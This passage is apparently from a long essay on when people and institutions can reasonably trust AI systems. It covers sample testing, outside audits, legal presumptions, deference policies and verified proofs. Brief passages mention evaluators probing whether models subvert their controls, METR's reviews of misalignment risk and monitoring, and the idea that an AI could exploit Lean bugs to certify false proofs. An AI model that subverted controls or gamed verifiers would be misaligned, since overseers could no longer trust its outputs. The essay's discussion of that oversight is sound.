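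Pharmacists also grow up in different families and study under different teachers, so a flaw in one person's upbringing doesn't affect the whole profession. If one pharmacist has learned to please customers above all else, the next may well correct that pharmacist's mistakes. But when a developer rewards the wrong behavior in training a chatbot, the same fault can appear in millions of conversations, and asking the chatbot again in a new window won't reveal it.

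In some respects, researchers can study models better than people. Järviniemi and colleagues could re-create the circumstances of an attack and question the model about them. Ibrahim and colleagues could train the same model twice, once to be warm and once to be cold, which nobody could do with a person. If researchers did this for long enough with systems that stayed the same, we might come to know as much about how models tend to behave as we do about people. But developers replace their models within months, and each time researchers have to check how much of what they learned still applies.

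## What institutions can rely on: their own tests, outside audits and legal rules

A public office that decides 20,000 disability claims a year can spend two months testing an AI system before relying on it, unlike a person with one question about ibuprofen, because the office will use the result 20,000 times. If reading a file in full takes about an hour, one member of staff can check 300 of the system's summaries against the files in eight weeks. This would give the office an error rate that no caseworker or claimant could have worked out alone.

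### Testing on past cases

Suppose staff pick 300 of last year's files at random, run them through the software and compare each summary with its file. Six summaries leave out something that could have changed the decision, so the observed error rate is 2%. Another 300 files might easily have produced three errors or ten, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 0.7% to 4.3%. Over a year's claims, that is about 150 to 860 bad summaries.

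The range accounts only for chance in which files were sampled. It applies to this version of the software and to files like last year's, so staff have to test again if the supplier installs a new model or the office starts using it for housing claims. It is also a poor guide to the error rate on unusual files. If only 30 of the 300 files were longer than 100 pages, and two of the six errors were in those files, the error rate for long files could be anything from 0.8% to 22%. An office worried about long files should include more of them in its sample.

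Staff can overlook a missing letter too, so an institution can have two people check the same summaries separately. Suppose the first finds five errors and the second finds four, including three that the first also found. The second person caught three of the first person's five, which suggests that the second person catches about 60% of all errors. Four errors would then be 60% of a total of six or seven. The pair found six between them, so they have probably missed one at most. This estimate is rough because the numbers are so small, and it will be too optimistic if both people notice the same obvious errors and miss the same subtle ones.

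Staff can test the software on old files in which a tribunal overturned the office's decision. The tribunal often names the letter that the office should have taken into account, and staff can check whether the software's summary mentions it. These files aren't a representative sample, since many claimants never appeal, but they are cases in which a mistake did harm.

The office also needs to know how well it would do without the software, because caseworkers who read 150 pages in a hurry miss letters too. If they miss a decisive letter in 5% of files, the summaries are an improvement on average, even though some claimants will lose because a summary left out a letter that a caseworker would have noticed.

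### Logs, contracts and a person who can stop

An institution can keep a log of which version of the model wrote each summary, what instructions it had and which pages it read. After the supplier's email warning that the software was skipping pages, the office can use this log to find and reopen the affected claims, instead of having to reopen every claim or leave the wrong decisions in place.

An institution can also refuse to buy the software unless the supplier agrees to certain terms, whereas a single user has to accept the standard ones. The most useful term to ask for is probably notice before any change of model, with the old version still available while staff rerun the 300 files. If the new version's error rate were 6%, they could expect about 18 errors instead of six. Staff should not share the files or the answers with the supplier, who might then tune the software to pass.

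Someone must have the authority to act on the test results. The head of the office is a better choice than the individual caseworkers, because the head sees the results and can suspend the software. As we saw, making each caseworker responsible for the summaries only gives the office someone to blame.

The office could also lose the ability to test. Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, argues that people who accept reliable answers without understanding them gradually become less able to do their jobs, and proposes norms for individuals, institutions and the law to prevent this. Hila wants people who can't evaluate a claim themselves to evaluate its source consistently. The office's test is one way to do this, but it depends on staff who can recognise a decisive letter, and caseworkers who have read only summaries for five years may not be able to.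 The office could guard against this by having them decide a share of claims from the full file, which would also provide a steady supply of test cases.

### What outside auditors can see and say

The office can test the software's output, but it can't check what the developer knows about the model and doesn't disclose. An outside auditor may be able to check this. Everyone else then has to take the auditor's word for how far to trust what the developer says.

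In October 2026, Anthropic began giving six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) compares these staff to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. The company says it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, so it shows the evidence to evaluators who publish their conclusions. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

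A month later, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* says the four organisations publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Each has a limited task. Six people from Apollo will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on them, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception. Goodfire, which studies the activity inside models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers.

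One of Apollo's conditions is that it can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, according to a statement from Apollo quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. Readers would then know that information is missing, but not what it is. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also describes the pilot as much more restrictive than that promise.

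#### Why a veto matters

Suppose 80% of models are sound, and an auditor passes 95% of sound models and 30% of unsound ones. A reader who sees a pass should be about 93% confident that the model is sound. If the company commissioned only this audit, a right to veto bad reports wouldn't change that figure, because the company would have published a pass anyway. But a company that hires three independent auditors and publishes only the best report can get a pass for an unsound model 66% of the time, so the reader's confidence should be only 86%. A veto also makes a missing report hard to interpret, and it may tempt an auditor to soften a report so that the company will release it.

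Even without a veto, the company usually decides whether an audit happens. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported in September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing.

Goldman's advice to look at an expert's interests also applies to auditors. Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not, partly because Anthropic can end the arrangement. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably exclude people with such ties. These concerns are a good reason to want several auditors with different backgrounds, but a weaker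 reason to dismiss what METR has published, some of which is unwelcome to Anthropic.

#### METR's verdict on Anthropic's risk report

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, assesses Anthropic's claim that its models posed little risk of catastrophe through misalignment. A model is misaligned if it pursues aims its developer didn't intend. The reviewers began before the new access terms and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it made no redactions.

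Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk as of July 2026, mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of safeguards or alignment training. But they called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples missing from the public version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public report would therefore have been too confident in the monitoring, and an auditor with private access can correct that kind of mistake.

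METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November and based on more access, was similarly mixed. It agreed that catastrophic risk from AI systems that automate AI research was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A committee of British MPs asked to see the information Anthropic had removed from a related METR report, but the company refused. Its head of UK and Ireland, White (2026), accepted in a letter of 4 December that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Much like a chatbot user, the MPs have a conclusion and a reason to respect its source but can't inspect the evidence.

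The person with the sore back can't learn from any of this how often Claude is wrong about medicines. The claims in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) are about matters such as whether models have strong hidden capabilities. A model could satisfy METR on every point and still confuse two drugs, and a model with dangerous hidden aims might know pharmacology very well. The *Risk Report* also includes Claude's own review of the assessment, which can't reassure anyone who doubts Claude.

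These audits give ordinary users some indirect evidence. If outsiders with private access find that a company describes its dangerous failures honestly, users have reason to trust its other statements a little more, including its published test scores. For the benefits office, though, 300 of its own files are far better evidence than any of these reviews.

### The presumption that computers work

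Under English common law, a court may presume that a machine was working properly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. This default trust resembles the non-reductionist view of testimony, on which hearers may believe what they are told unless they have reason not to.

Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required prosecutors to show that a computer had been operating properly before they could use its records. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repeal in 1997. It thought the requirement had become impractical and that most computer errors were either immediately obvious or caused by someone entering the wrong data. Parliament repealed the section in 1999, leaving the common-law presumption that computers work properly.

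That year the Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system now owned by Fujitsu, in its branches. Self-employed sub-postmasters run most branches, and their contracts made them liable for losses. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office often demanded that sub-postmasters make it up and prosecuted them for theft or false accounting. Over about 15 years, courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that involved Horizon, including many who had taken nothing.

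In theory, sub-postmasters could defeat the presumption with evidence of a fault, but all they could see was a shortfall on the screen. Fujitsu held the detailed transaction data and a log of known errors, and the Post Office, often the prosecutor, decided what to disclose. The Post Office told many sub-postmasters who reported problems that nobody else had them, and for years it denied that Fujitsu's staff could alter branch accounts remotely. Seema Misra's defence repeatedly asked for more of Horizon's data but didn't get what it needed. A jury convicted her in 2010, and the judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant.

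The evidence reached court only after 555 claimants sued together. In 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could cause shortfalls and that its early version was not remotely robust. In 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in one judgment, including Misra's, and in 2024 Parliament quashed hundreds more by statute.

Goldberg and Henderson hold that a hearer may trust by default only while staying alert to signs of trouble. In the Horizon cases, the people who knew of such signs had reasons not to reveal them, so their absence in court was very weak evidence that the system worked. Trusting by default is reasonable only if someone who looks for faults has a fair chance of finding them.

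The presumption also hid a statistical mistake, which was to judge the system by its accuracy across all branches instead of its accuracy among those with shortfalls. Imagine 10,000 branches in a year when 20 people steal and a bug creates 20 false shortfalls. The system's accounts are right for 99.8% of branches but wrong for half of the 40 with shortfalls, which are the only ones prosecutors look at. The benefits office could make the same mistake if it used a model to pick out suspicious claims and quoted the model's accuracy across all claims.

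Restoring section 69 might not have been enough. Courts had accepted fairly thin evidence under it, such as a store detective's testimony that the tills worked normally, and someone at the Post Office could have given similar evidence about Horizon. From January to April 2025, the Ministry of Justice consulted on reform, including how to treat software differently from simple devices such as breathalysers, but the consultation did not itself change the law.

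#### A proposed American rule

Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would apply when a party in a US federal court offers machine-generated evidence without an expert witness, and a human giving the same evidence would have to qualify as an expert. The party would have to meet the standard for expert testimony by showing that the output was more likely than not the product of sufficient data and reliable methods, reliably applied to the case. The outputs of simple scientific instruments would be exempt.

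This is close to what a local reductionist would demand, since the court would need positive evidence about this system on this question before admitting its output. Under such a rule, a prosecutor who relied on a program's analysis of a defendant's accounts couldn't just point out that the defence had found no bug. But a small firm may be unable to afford the evidence that its software works, and a judge may be no better at assessing a developer's tests than a patient is.

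The federal judiciary published the proposal in August 2025 and accepted comments until February 2026. On the usual timetable, it could take effect no earlier than December 2027, and only if the Supreme Court adopted it and Congress let it stand.

### Who has to check

Courts have been much stricter with lawyers who rely on chatbots. The two lawyers fined in 2023 for citing invented cases were early examples of a now common problem. By November 2025, a public database kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin contained more than 500 court decisions about material invented by AI, and it has grown since.

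In *Ayinde v Haringey*, a leading English judgment from June 2025, the High Court ruled on two cases together. In one of them, a claimant suing a bank had cited 45 cases, 18 of which did not exist. He had done the research with AI tools, and his solicitor had relied on it. The court held that lawyers who use AI for research have a professional duty to check the results against authoritative sources, such as the official law reports, before using them. The duty also applies to lawyers who rely on someone else's AI research.

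The rule makes sense for citations because a lawyer can find out in minutes whether a case exists, while a judge would need longer. It would make less sense to impose the same duty on a caseworker, who would have to read the 150 pages that the summary was meant to replace. In that case, it is more sensible to make the office responsible for checking a sample of the summaries.

Customers may also be entitled to rely on a company's chatbot without checking. In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could apply for a reduced bereavement fare after travelling. The reply linked to a page that contradicted this. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but in 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia held the airline liable. The tribunal saw no reason why Moffatt should have known that one part of the website was more accurate than another.

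Warning users that a chatbot can be wrong can help a company defend itself in court. ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement, and Walters sued OpenAI for defamation. In 2025, a court in the US state of Georgia ruled for OpenAI, partly because ChatGPT had warned the journalist that it could be wrong, and he had soon found out that it was. A defamation ruling doesn't settle when a user can sue over bad advice, but this one suggests that the more clearly a company tells people not to rely on its chatbot, the less responsible it will be if they do.

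Liability gives users a reason to trust a chatbot only through its effect on the company. An airline that has to honour its chatbot's promises will want to test what the chatbot says about fares. A customer who relies on a false promise may also be protected, because they can claim the money. But compensation won't undo a bleed for the person with the sore back, and to get it they would have to prove that the chatbot's advice caused the bleed.

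### Whether AI should replace human intermediaries

Most people learn about science from doctors, journalists and teachers, not from scientists. Chatbots now do some of this work, and governments and platforms use AI to decide which claims count as misinformation. *Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?* argues against giving AI a privileged position in this role. It holds that a network of human intermediaries who challenge each other sustains "external trust", the trust that non-experts place in experts, as distinct from the trust that experts have in one another.

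Its main argument is that the designers of a fact-checking system face a circular problem. They need to know that the system is reliable to know that the claims it flagged are misinformation, but they need to know that those claims are misinformation to know that the system is reliable. Following expert consensus doesn't fully solve this. Experts sometimes agree for practical reasons despite unresolved doubts, and the most securely agreed facts, such as that the Sun is a star, are seldom disputed in politics. Designers can test samples of the system's decisions, but according to the paper, these samples are too small to show how well it performs elsewhere, so people have to find the remaining mistakes through public debate.

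The circle matters less when someone can establish the answer another way. Staff at the benefits office read the files to check whether the software's summaries are complete. An institution can also check a chatbot's claims about drug interactions independently, at least where pharmacologists have good evidence. A slogan like "killer vaccine", the paper's main example, is much harder to check. Some people do die after vaccination, so each figure behind the slogan may be accurate, but the slogan is misleading because it assumes an absurdly high standard of safety. Nobody can write an answer key that lists every such slogan in advance.

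The case for AI is that it is fast and cheap. A system that handles millions of claims may do more good than harm even if it judges the hard ones badly, and people who can't get an appointment may have no human intermediary to consult. Marchal and colleagues expect AI agents to take on roles such as educator and journalist. They call for competence and falsifiability in the agents themselves, technical records of where information came from, and "knowledge sanctuaries" that protect people's ability to manage without AI, but they don't propose keeping agents out of these roles. They also warn that human review of the agents' output could become obsolete.

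I think the paper is right that the human web is worth protecting, but keeping humans in it isn't enough. If the pharmacist, the health reporter and the school nurse all get their answers from the same model, a patient who consults all three may not realize that the answers come from one source. Their disagreements are useful only while some of them still check their answers against something else.

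### Grounds that users can inherit

Someone else's test can give a user reason to trust a system if it covered this version and questions like the user's, the tester would have told users about a bad result, and the user knows enough about both facts to take them into account.

A hospital could meet these conditions with a notice on its chatbot: "In November our pharmacists checked 300 of this version's answers about drug interactions and found three wrong. If you have ever had a stomach ulcer, call them first." A patient who trusts the hospital's pharmacists would learn that the error rate is probably below 3%, and that it may not apply to them if they have had an ulcer. The usual warning that a chatbot can make mistakes includes neither fact. METR's reviews meet the second condition better than most published scores do, but they don't meet the first for anyone asking about medicines.

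Caseworkers can share the benefits office's reasons for relying on the software if the head gives them the results, including the separate figure for long files. A low error rate doesn't help a claimant whose letter the software left out, but claimants have a way to check that the sub-postmasters lacked. They usually know which letter matters most, and can see within a minute whether a one-page summary mentions it. If the office sends each claimant the summary before deciding, with a right to have someone read the whole file, the person with the most to lose gets a fair and easy chance to give a reason not to rely on it.

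## How far to defer: replacing your judgment, weighing the answer or checking it

The person with the sore back once heard that antidepressants and painkillers don't mix, but the chatbot's answer is that an occasional tablet is fine. Suppose they have some reason to trust it about medicines. They could accept its answer and drop the old warning, weigh one against the other, or ask a pharmacist. The best choice depends on how the chatbot's reliability compares with their own and on how serious a mistake would be.

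### Replacing your own reasons

Some philosophers think we should let an authority's verdict on a question replace our own reasons. They call this preemption. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz developed the idea for authorities that tell us what to do, and Linda Zagzebski extended it to belief. Zagzebski explains in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* (2014) that we should let someone's belief replace our own reasons if we conscientiously judge that we are more likely to reach the truth by believing what they believe than by working it out ourselves. She allows that even a GPS system can be an authority, so a chatbot could be one too.

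The main argument for preemption concerns track records, and Raz illustrated it with buying and selling shares. Suppose an investor is wrong more often than a financial adviser. If the investor makes up their own mind first and then gives the adviser's opinion some extra weight, they will be wrong as rarely as the adviser when they end up agreeing, but as often as before when they still overrule the adviser. So they can match the adviser's record only by following the adviser every time.

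Suppose a system answers about 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly, a user answers about 70% correctly, and their errors are independent. Out of 100 questions, we should expect these results.

| | System right | System wrong |
|---|---|---|
| User right | 63 | 7 |
| User wrong | 27 | 3 |

The user and the system disagree on 34 questions, and the system is right on 27 of those, or 79%. A user who always follows the system gets 90 questions right, while one who overrules it in a random half of their disagreements gets only 80. To get more than 90 right, the user would have to be right more than half the time when overruling the system, but the user is right in only 21% of all disagreements.

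Now suppose the user doesn't know how good the system is. There is an even chance that it is right 90% of the time or only 50% of the time, no better than a coin toss. Its expected accuracy is 70%, the same as the user's. When the two disagree, each is equally likely to be right, so the user has no reason to follow the system. The track-record argument therefore works only for someone who already knows that the system is more reliable than they are. Zagzebski's condition also excludes this user, because they can't conscientiously judge that the system is better without a way to compare it with themselves.

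A person who would otherwise guess has less to lose by deferring. Their guesses are right 50% of the time, so a source that is right 70% of the time on average is more likely to be correct, and they have no reasons of their own for it to replace. But an answer that is 70% likely to be true may still be too uncertain to act on.

The philosopher Arnon Keren accepts preemption but thinks this argument overlooks an option. An investor can only sell or not sell, whereas someone deciding what to believe can also suspend judgement. They would miss some truths by suspending judgement in some disagreements, but they would also avoid some mistakes. Zagzebski replies that an authority can suspend judgement too, and that we do best to follow it in this as well. That reply is good if the authority is a pharmacist who admits when she isn't sure, but weaker if it is a chatbot that guesses when it doesn't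 know, because the user can't tell when to suspend judgement.

In another well-known objection, a trusted doctor tells a patient to take 4,000 pills. The patient should refuse, but it is hard to see how they could if the doctor's verdict has replaced all their own reasons. Preemptionists can answer that the patient should stop treating the doctor as an authority, because the patient is surer that 4,000 pills would be dangerous than that the doctor is competent. This answer seems right, but preemptionists who give it must accept that patients need their own reasons to judge whether someone is still an authority. It also works only for verdicts that sound absurd.

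### Weighing the answer

On the total evidence view, people should weigh an authority's verdict together with their other reasons. Lange defends this view for AI systems and thinks preemption, in which the verdict replaces those reasons, is riskier with them than with human experts. A system's good record may lead users to assume that it has already considered everything they know, and the system shows no hesitation when it is wrong. A doctor who adopts an AI system's diagnosis may also give up their own reasons without getting any from the system.

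Lange still recommends deferring by default to a system that the user has recognised as an authority. The user should withhold or reconsider this deference in four situations:

1. The claim lies outside the domain in which people have validated the system.
2. There is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making errors.
3. A comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees.
4. The user has independent evidence that the system plausibly didn't consider.

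Someone who can't assess the system's reliability will struggle to apply most of these conditions. The person with the sore back doesn't know whether anyone validated the chatbot on drug interactions. They would have to check many answers to notice a recurring error, as the benefits office can by testing 300 summaries. They can easily find out whether a pharmacist disagrees with the chatbot, but they can't tell whether the two are comparably reliable. That matters little in practice, because they have good reasons to trust pharmacists and few to trust the chatbot.

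Missing evidence is easier to spot, because users know what they typed. If a user didn't mention an old ulcer, the chatbot can't have taken it into account. Lange suggests that the user either give the system the missing information and ask again, or weigh that information themselves. But someone who knows no pharmacology may not realise that an ulcer matters.

Lange says the user should defer if none of the four conditions applies. That is reasonable when the system has a well-established advantage over the user. But a user who can't assess the system would miss most problems, so it would be a mistake to defer just because they haven't noticed one. Lange accepts that few current systems will easily qualify as authorities. Narrow medical-imaging systems can come close if they have gone through rigorous clinical validation and doctors can question odd results.

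A later paper, *Calibrated Epistemic Deference to Conversational AI in Mental Healthcare* (Lange, 2026), is more helpful to a user who can't assess the source. It proposes giving a chatbot's output weight in proportion to its demonstrated reliability. A chatbot with little demonstrated reliability would then get little weight, but still some. Similarly, under the formula for sources of unknown reliability, the chatbot's approval raised a 10% probability to 25%. Lange also objects to preemption in therapy for a reason unrelated to accuracy. Therapy aims to develop patients' self-knowledge and critical reflection, and patients who let a chatbot's verdicts replace their own reasons would neglect both.

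### How well people weigh

A preemptionist can reply that people are bad at weighing, however sensible it sounds. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides some evidence for this. It combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with an AI system did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.23 standard deviations.

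When the system was better than the person, the combination did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the system alone, but when the person was better, it did 0.46 standard deviations better than the person alone. In nearly all the experiments, the person made the final decision. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the difference with two tasks from one earlier study.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
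|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Their explanation is that people who are good at a task are also good at recognising when to trust the system, while people who are bad at the task overrule the system at the wrong moments.

The hotel reviews support preemption, since participants would have gained four percentage points by always following the system. But on the birds they would have lost 17. Someone who doesn't know whether they are better or worse than the system can't tell which task their situation resembles. If both are equally likely, always following the system gives 73% accuracy, relying on oneself gives 68%, and weighing gives about 80%. Two tasks are too few to generalise much from, but they show that a person who weighs imperfectly can still do better than one who defers to a source they can't assess.

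These experiments used systems much weaker than today's, which probably outperform people on more tasks. That should make preemption a better policy wherever someone has established that the system outperforms people. Vaccaro and colleagues also found that showing people the system's explanations or confidence made no significant difference, so a chatbot that explains itself well may not help users weigh its answers.

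*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial in which chatbots did far better alone than with their users. The trial had 1,298 British participants and ten medical scenarios. According to Nature Asia (2026), the researchers read 30 of the conversations and found that participants often gave the chatbot incomplete or incorrect information. The chatbots also sometimes gave misleading answers.

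Preemption wouldn't have solved this, because a participant who left out an important symptom could have accepted the chatbot's verdict completely and still been wrong. The relevant comparison for the track-record argument is between the user's own reliability and that of the answers they actually get, which may be much less reliable than the chatbot's score on complete case descriptions suggests. The models in the trial, such as GPT-4o, are old, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing information.

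People also seem to pay little attention to a chatbot's record when deciding how far to follow it. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) introduced 490 participants to AdviceAI, a chatbot they had instructed to give useful advice to some participants and useless advice to the others. When one participant asked about teammates who weren't doing their share, the useless version recommended daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plant. AdviceAI then gave its opinion on a moral dilemma, such as whether to sell a laptop to an uncle for the agreed $200 or online for $300.

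Participants who had seen the useless advice rated AdviceAI much lower, but the researchers found no significant difference in how far its opinion moved them. In another experiment, with 663 people, AdviceAI recommended the selfish option and was about as persuasive when it gave no reasons as when it gave good ones. When it gave absurd reasons, such as a claim that laptops become sentient and feel underappreciated, people moved about seven points in the opposite direction on a 100-point scale. Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to each piece of advice as long as it seems good enough.

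*Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures*, a 2026 study of 6,896 people in 12 countries, reports a similar gap between trust and behaviour. Participants trusted AI advisers less than human ones but still tended to move towards the AI's advice.

This is a problem for the total evidence view as practical advice, because weighing an answer properly means giving it less weight if the source has a poor record. It is also a problem for preemption, because people who follow bad advisers as readily as good ones will let bad advisers replace their judgement. Moral dilemmas have no agreed correct answers, so the experiments don't show that participants became less accurate. Still, it seems wise for users to decide in advance which kinds of answer they will accept from a chatbot, instead of judging each one by how good it sounds.

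### What a mistake would cost

Checking is often better than either preemption or weighing, but it takes time. Let *p* be the probability that an answer is true, *L* the average loss from acting on it if it is false, and *c* the cost of a check that would reveal the mistake. A user should accept the answer unchecked only if

(1 − *p*) × *L* < *c*.

If a mistake would lose 1,000 and a check costs 20, accepting the answer unchecked is worthwhile only when *p*, the probability that it is right, is above 98%. Someone who is 95% sure should check, because they would lose 50 on average if they didn't. If the check catches only 80% of mistakes, the break-even probability falls to 97.5%.

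The loss is an average because a wrong answer often does no harm. If one wrong answer in 100 leads to a stomach bleed, and the person counts a bleed as a loss of 100,000, then *L* is 1,000.

Preemption and weighing can lead to different decisions about checking. If the system is right 90% of the time and the user 70%, then on a yes-or-no question the user should believe the system under both policies, but with different levels of confidence. A preemptionist is 90% confident whether or not they agree with the system. Someone who weighs both opinions should be about 95% confident when they agree and 79% when they disagree, provided their reasons are independent of the system's. If a mistake costs 300 and a check costs 20, checking is worthwhile only when confidence is below about 93%. The preemptionist therefore checks every answer, while the person who weighs checks only when they disagree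 with the system.

#### When you know only a range

Suppose again that a mistake costs 1,000 and a check costs 20, but the user knows only that *p* lies somewhere between 90% and 99.5%. Accepting the answer unchecked then costs between 5 and 100 on average. If their best estimate is 96%, they can expect to lose 40 by not checking, so they should check. If they can't settle on an estimate, they can compare how much they could lose by choosing wrongly. A needless check wastes at most 15, but failing to check could cost 80 more than checking, so a cautious person would check.

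Often the whole range of estimates leads to the same decision. The earlier estimates for the tablet ran from 12% to 68%, all far below 98%, so the person with the sore back should ask a pharmacist. For someone choosing a café, a bad lunch might be a loss of 10 and the effort of reading reviews a loss of 20. They should accept the chatbot's suggestion whatever *p* is, because even a lunch that was certain to be bad would be a smaller loss than reading the reviews.

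The person with the sore back may do better to take paracetamol than to check the chatbot's answer. Suppose paracetamol is safe for them but works a little less well, which they count as a loss of 5. Ibuprofen would then be the better choice only if the chatbot's reassurance about it was at least 99.5% likely to be true. If the chatbot wrongly warned them against ibuprofen, they would lose only 5 by taking paracetamol, so they can follow a warning without checking it.

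In the benefits office, reading a full file might cost £30 of staff time, and a wrongly refused claim might cost the claimant £5,000. The break-even error rate is then 0.6%. If summaries leave out something decisive in 18% of the longest files and 0.2% of the others, caseworkers should read the longest files in full and rely on the summaries for the rest. But if the office counts only its own loss from a wrong decision, say £100 for an appeal, it will conclude that no file is worth reading in full. The rule gives a fair result only if the calculation includes the claimant's loss.

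### When checking is cheap

If checking an answer takes almost no effort, a user can always check it, and the source's reliability matters much less. Mathematics now has examples of this. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s about the determinant and the permanent, two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers. Their formulas differ only in their plus and minus signs. There are fast ways to calculate the determinant, but the new proofs show that the number of additions and multiplications needed for the permanent grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the grid.

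Anthropic's paper is 70 pages long and lists no human author, but both proofs come with a version for Lean, a program that checks whether each step follows from the ones before it. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, points out that this certifies them well beyond what a mathematics journal normally demands. A mathematician can therefore accept the result without knowing how often Claude makes mistakes in long proofs, which they would need to know to believe it on Claude's word alone.

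They still have to rely on Lean and on a person's check of the theorem statement. Lean checks the theorem as written in its language, and a person has to confirm that it matches the paper's, with the same definitions and no extra assumptions, as 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026) explains. That means reading the statement and its definitions, which is much less work than following all 73,000 lines of Anthropic's Lean code.

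Lean could also be faulty. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Aaronson recalls that past bugs allowed proofs that 0 = 1, and he thinks a sufficiently motivated AI could exploit such flaws to prove something false. But when he wrote, on 20 November, nobody had needed to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, while several without one had been retracted. Mathematicians can look up this record and keep testing Lean, but they know much less about how a new model performs.

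Outsiders can check a result only if someone publishes the work behind it. When OpenAI announced its result on the Navier–Stokes equations in September, it described the proof on a press call but had not yet published it, according to The Next Web, so outsiders had to take the company's word. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had posted proofs of related results with Lean versions that anyone could check.

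Even a poor source can be useful if its answers are easy to check reliably. If only one in ten of a system's proofs is correct, and a checker rejects all the others, a user will need about ten attempts on average to get a correct proof. The low success rate slows the search but doesn't make the proof that passes less trustworthy.

Outside mathematics, a user can sometimes separate the parts of an answer that are quick to check from those that aren't. The person with the sore back can look up the general risk of combining ibuprofen with sertraline in a minute, and needs to ask a pharmacist only whether one tablet is safe for them. The benefits office could ask its supplier to add a page number to every statement in a summary, so that a caseworker could check any of them in seconds. The caseworker would still have to read the whole file to find out whether the summary had left out a letter.
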